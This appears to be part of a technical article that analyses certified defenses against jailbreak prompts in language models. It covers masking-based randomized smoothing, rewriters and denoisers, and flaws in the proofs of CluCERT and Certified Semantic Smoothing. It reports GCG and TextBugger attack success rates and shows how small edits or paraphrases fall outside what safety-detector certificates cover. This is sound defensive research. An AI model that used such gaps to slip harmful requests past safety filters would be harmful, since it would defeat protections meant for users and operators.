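RESTA can also use noise that lengthens or shortens each vector but keeps it on the same line through zero, because the direction may carry meaning. This noise can't support the same certificate. If two tokens' vectors point in different directions, their noisy versions lie on different lines, which meet only at zero, so the total variation distance is 1 however strong the noise is. Another option in RESTA adds noise only at right angles to the vector. This puts the noisy versions of different tokens on different planes, so the distance is again 1. These limits follow from how the noise is defined, and either kind may still work well against actual attacks.

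## Adding fixed noise before the rewriting

A defense can use a paraphraser and still have a neighborhood guarantee if it first masks some of the prompt's words at random. A language model then writes a complete text from the remaining words, and the base classifier f labels that text. An attacker's edit can affect the paraphraser only through the words that stay visible, and we already know how to calculate how often the masked copies of two texts are identical.

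The latent design used the same order, adding noise before the decoder. Masking needs no encoder, so it doesn't require a proof of how far an edit can move a prompt's encoding.

### Why the rewriter needs no formula

Let ν(z|x) be the probability that the noise turns text x into the damaged copy z, and let h(z) be the probability that z gets label A after rewriting. The vote share of A at x is

p_A(x) = Σ ν(z|x) · h(z),

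where the sum runs over all damaged copies. At another text x′, ν changes but h doesn't, because the rewriter and f receive only z. Since h(z) always lies between 0 and 1, the vote shares at x and x′ can't differ by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the two noise distributions.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. If rewriting made the copies of x easier to distinguish from those of x′, anyone with the damaged copies could run the rewriter on them, so the damaged copies would already have been that easy to distinguish.

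The rewriter counts as part of the base classifier for the certificate, so it can be a commercial model with hidden probabilities and can choose its words at random. The quality of its rewrites affects only the vote share.

In the earlier example of a 20-word text with two words visible in each copy, suppose f gives label A to 80% of the masked copies. The certificate then covers three changed words, because A still gets at least 51.6% of the vote. If a language model fills in the blanks first and A's share rises to 95%, the certificate covers five. No rewriter could extend it to six, because 52% of the copies show at least one of six changed words.

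### What the rewriter may receive

The proof fails if the rewriter gets any information about x beyond the damaged copy. This can happen by accident, for example when the rewriter runs in a conversation that already contains the user's prompt, or when another program chooses the rewriter's instruction based on the original. In both cases h depends on x as well as z.

Discarding some of the copies can also break the proof. Suppose a filter rejects half of the rewritten copies as incoherent, and of the rest, 90% get label A and 10% get label B. A then has 45% of all the copies and B has 5%, so a TV shift of slightly more than 0.20 could put B ahead by turning accepted votes for A into accepted votes for B. Calculating from only the accepted copies would wrongly imply that A wins for any TV below 0.40.

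The correct calculation keeps the rejected copies in the total and allows a TV below 0.20. This works if the filter uses only the damaged copy and its rewriting, but not if it compares the rewriting with x, because the same rewriting could then pass for x and fail for x′.

If a rewrite fails, retrying on the same damaged copy is harmless because the retry is part of the rewriter. Drawing a new damaged copy instead amounts to filtering.

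### From image denoisers to language models

The idea comes from image classification. Randomized smoothing needs a classifier that still works under heavy noise, and most existing classifiers don't. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a network that removes Gaussian noise from images, called a denoiser, in front of an unchanged classifier, and applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues to the two networks together.

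On ImageNet, adding a denoiser in front of a standard network raised the share of images it labeled correctly with a certified radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The share was 31% when the denoiser was trained on substitute classifiers, without access to the network's internals. A network trained directly on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison. The method was also applied to commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the networks.

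Salman and colleagues stress that their denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defense added, not the attacker's changes. They trained some denoisers to reproduce the original image and others to preserve the label that the classifier gave it. The second goal generally worked better, because a denoised image can look right and still get the wrong label. The theorem holds with either goal.

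Later work replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that removing the noise in many steps is slow and lets errors build up, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image. Researchers therefore proposed removing all the noise in one step. A language model that fills in missing words can make similar mistakes, which also lose votes but don't invalidate the certificate.

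Ji, Hou and others who worked on SemanticSmooth applied the idea to language models in 2024 as self-denoised smoothing. According to *CluCERT*, their method masks words at random and has a language model fill in the blanks. If the model receives only the masked text, the masking certificate still holds.

*CluCERT* compares this method with plain masking and its own method. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words, with GPT-3.5 as the classifier. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and the other two are the review and news datasets used for RanMASK.

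| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Masking, then a language model fills the blanks | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Filling in the blanks increased the average radius by 0.1 to 0.3 words. The article's objection is that nobody checks the language model's choices, which may change the meaning. The proof doesn't need such a check, because a bad choice can only take votes away from the winning label. CluCERT's proof fails because it adds these checks.

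### Why CluCERT's certificate doesn't hold

CluCERT processes a text in four stages:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method masks a random selection of these words and replaces each masked word with a similar one.
3. It groups the resulting copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

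*CluCERT* uses the masking proof. If the mask hides every changed word, the two texts are supposed to produce the same copy and get the same label. This requires the replacements to depend only on the visible words. But the method finds them by looking up the hidden word in WordNet, a dictionary of word relationships, and in lists of similar words.

In the article's opening example, an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite" in a sentence about an airline. If the mask hides this word, the replacement might be "considerate" in the original sentence and "courteous" in the altered one. The two copies would still differ, and f could give them different labels, even though the proof counts them as identical.

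A proof for this kind of replacement would have to calculate the overlap between the synonym lists, as SAFER does. Alternatively, a language model could choose the replacements from the visible words alone, as in self-denoised smoothing.

Clustering causes a separate problem, because the largest group can change. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies form one group and all get label A, while the other 400 form a second group and all get B. After clustering, A has 100% of the vote, and the masking calculation would allow almost half of the copies to change. But if slightly more than 100 copies move from the first group to the second, the second becomes the largest and B has 100% of the vote.

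The article's theorem that clustering increases the certified radius assumes that clustering raises the winning label's share. It then puts the higher share into the original formula, which is for a vote over all the copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound has a similar problem, since it requires independent votes but the choice of group depends on the whole sample. Counting the discarded copies as votes against A would make the result valid for the unfiltered vote, provided the copies themselves met the conditions, but clustering could then only reduce the radius.

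The method also uses BERT to compare each copy with the original text and drops those below a similarity threshold. This filter depends on x.

The first stage limits the certificate further because the radius counts changes in the shortened text, not the full text. One edit to the full text may lead the language model to keep a different set of words, which could change many positions in the shortened text. The researchers applied the same shortening to the two comparison methods, so those radii have the same limitation. Shortening each copy after the masking would avoid this problem.

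Finally, the article replaces a worst-case factor with the vote share, as RanMASK does. This substitution isn't valid for every choice of words, so the numbers in the table are not proven radii for the original texts.

CluCERT may still be a useful defense. On SST2, with the open model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 44.6% against self-denoised smoothing and 52.3% against masking alone. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing, because looking up synonyms takes less time than generating text.

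### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng and colleagues' defense, Certified Semantic Smoothing, masks only the user's part of the prompt, which they call "semantic." Despite its name, the defense doesn't paraphrase prompts or compare their meanings.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful prompts from incomplete text, rather than using a separate rewriter. The fine-tuning plays the same role as a denoiser, and the theorem applies for the same reason.

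The perturbation set contains prompts in which at most R of the user's tokens are replaced and the rest stay in the same positions. The article also lists insertions and deletions among the attacker's options, but the proof doesn't cover them.

On GCG prompts, with 70% of the tokens visible, the article reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. A separate test with the same setting gives a median of 8. Both tests used harmful requests from JailbreakBench and AdvBench. These radii would be very large for masking, but they depend on the printed condition, which is too weak, as explained earlier.

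The correct condition rules out any certificate at this setting. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a changed token is visible in 70% of the copies. In the worst case, the attacker changes the vote on all of those copies, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 30%. The table shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify at several settings. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

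| Visible tokens | Median radius reported | Largest radius possible | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend the 70% setting because it preserves the model's general ability. A valid certificate for several tokens would need one of the first two settings, where the model loses much of that ability.

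Even the printed condition doesn't account for the reported radii. With 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote at the 70% setting would satisfy the condition for at most seven tokens, which is below both the median and the mean of the reported radii.

None of this affects the measured attack rates. At the 70% setting, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### Certificates for safety detectors

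Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to mark prompts as harmful or harmless. They first mask each token, or replace it with a random token, with a fixed probability. A separate model then cleans up the result. Their proof uses only the distribution of the noise.

For a GPT-4o detector on 50 harmful requests, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking. Both averages are based on a million noisy copies per request and a confidence level of 99%.

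These radii depend on a very low voting threshold. The smoothed detector marks a prompt as harmful if at least 0.0046% of its copies (about one in 22,000) get that label, rather than requiring a majority. With a threshold this low, a radius is possible even when the copies of two texts rarely match.

For example, suppose each token has a 10% chance of being masked and the detector marks 99.9% of a request's copies as harmful. If an attacker changes two tokens, the mask hides both in 1% of the copies. The guaranteed share of harmful labels is then 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009. This is far below one half but well above the threshold, so the certificate covers two changed tokens.

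In six representative test configurations, Chen and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius to zero, which leaves no guarantee. With masking, this happens because the noise level is 10%, so the mask hides even a single changed token in only 10% of the copies.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between the threshold and the radius. It extends these certificates to prompts that combine text with an image, and proves that certifying the two parts separately isn't enough, because an attack may stay within the limit for each part and still change the label when it alters both.

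A low threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. If only 0.0046% of a prompt's copies get a harmful label, ten copies have about a 0.05% chance of including one, and a 99% chance requires about 100,000 copies. The threshold must still be high enough to let ordinary prompts through. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using a set of harmless prompts, and note that this doesn't provide an independent estimate of how often the detector would block harmless users.

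A much larger radius could force the detector to mark harmless prompts as harmful, since changing two words, such as an action and its target, can make a harmful request harmless. For each request, Chen and colleagues estimated by hand the largest number of token changes that could not remove the harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, only slightly more than the certified radius for GPT-4o.

### One request and its paraphrase

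A natural paraphrase usually changes many more words than these certificates cover. In an example from Lin and colleagues, DR-Smoothing rewrites a harmless request. The table splits the request and the rewritten version into matching parts and counts the word edits in each.

| Original | Rewriting | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Write a letter | Compose a message | 2 |
| to a friend | to a friend | 0 |
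| in all | using only | 2 |
| lowercase letters | lowercase letters | 0 |
| ask them to | encouraging them to | 1 |
| go and vote | participate in the voting process | 5 |

Turning the 16-word original into the 18-word rewriting takes at least ten edits (eight substitutions and two insertions). The largest average in the comparison of masking methods was 3.51 words, for news items that are usually longer than this request.

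Masking can't certify this paraphrase because its certificates exclude insertions, and the paraphrase adds two words. Even without those, eight substitutions would be too many. With the strongest possible masking, which leaves one of the 16 words visible, half of the copies would show a changed word, and that could reduce a unanimous vote to a tie.

The random deletion method of Huang and colleagues allows insertions. With a vote share of 0.95, their formula would certify ten edits only if each word had at least a 94.2% chance of deletion. The average copy would then contain less than one word of the request, too little for a language model to work out what the user wants.

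Replacing "lowercase" with "uppercase" in the original is a single substitution, so a certificate with a radius of one covers it, even though it reverses one of the user's requirements. Chen and colleagues also conclude that counting changed tokens can miss a change in meaning, and suggest that future certificates may need a distance measure that tracks meaning more closely.

Adding a rewriter after the masking step doesn't change what the certificate covers. If a user submits a paraphrase instead of the original request, the defense masks words in the paraphrase, so most of the masked copies differ from those of the original before they reach the rewriter. The rewriter may still turn both sets of copies into similar requests, but the proof can't rely on that.

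### A radius for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

DR-Smoothing already has the right structure, since it randomly edits each copy before a language model rewrites it. Lin and colleagues cite denoised smoothing as their inspiration. Their published theorem concerns the refusal rate for one fixed prompt, but one could instead use the random edits to calculate a radius.

At the settings they tested, that radius would be zero. The defense disrupts 5% or 10% of the prompt. Suppose it replaces 10% of the words with random ones and an attacker has changed one word. The defense overwrites that word in about 10% of the copies, so the total variation distance is about 0.9. If the chatbot refuses 95% of the copies of the original prompt, the guaranteed refusal rate for the altered prompt is 5%. A defense that only inserts words is even less useful for a proof, because it never removes the changed word.

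A majority vote needs much more noise. With a refusal share of 0.95, randomly replacing 60% of the words would certify the vote against one changed word, 80% against two, and 90% against five. But the refusal share would have to stay at 0.95 even though the rewriter received mostly random words. Replacing 90% of the 16-word request would leave one or two of its original words.

The alternative is to lower the threshold, as in the safety detector. If 10% of the words are replaced and the refusal share is 0.95, a rule that refuses whenever more than 4% of the copies are refused would certify one changed word. But users would then get an answer to a harmless prompt only if the chatbot answered at least 96% of the prompt's copies.

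DR-Smoothing would also need to withhold the original prompt from the rewriting step. In the version with a learned policy, the policy network would have to choose the alteration using only the damaged copy.

The final step causes less trouble for refusals. If a certificate guarantees that the vote will be to refuse every prompt within the radius, the chatbot never sends a new reply to those prompts. A certificate for a decision to answer would not cover the reply itself, which the chatbot writes from the original prompt.
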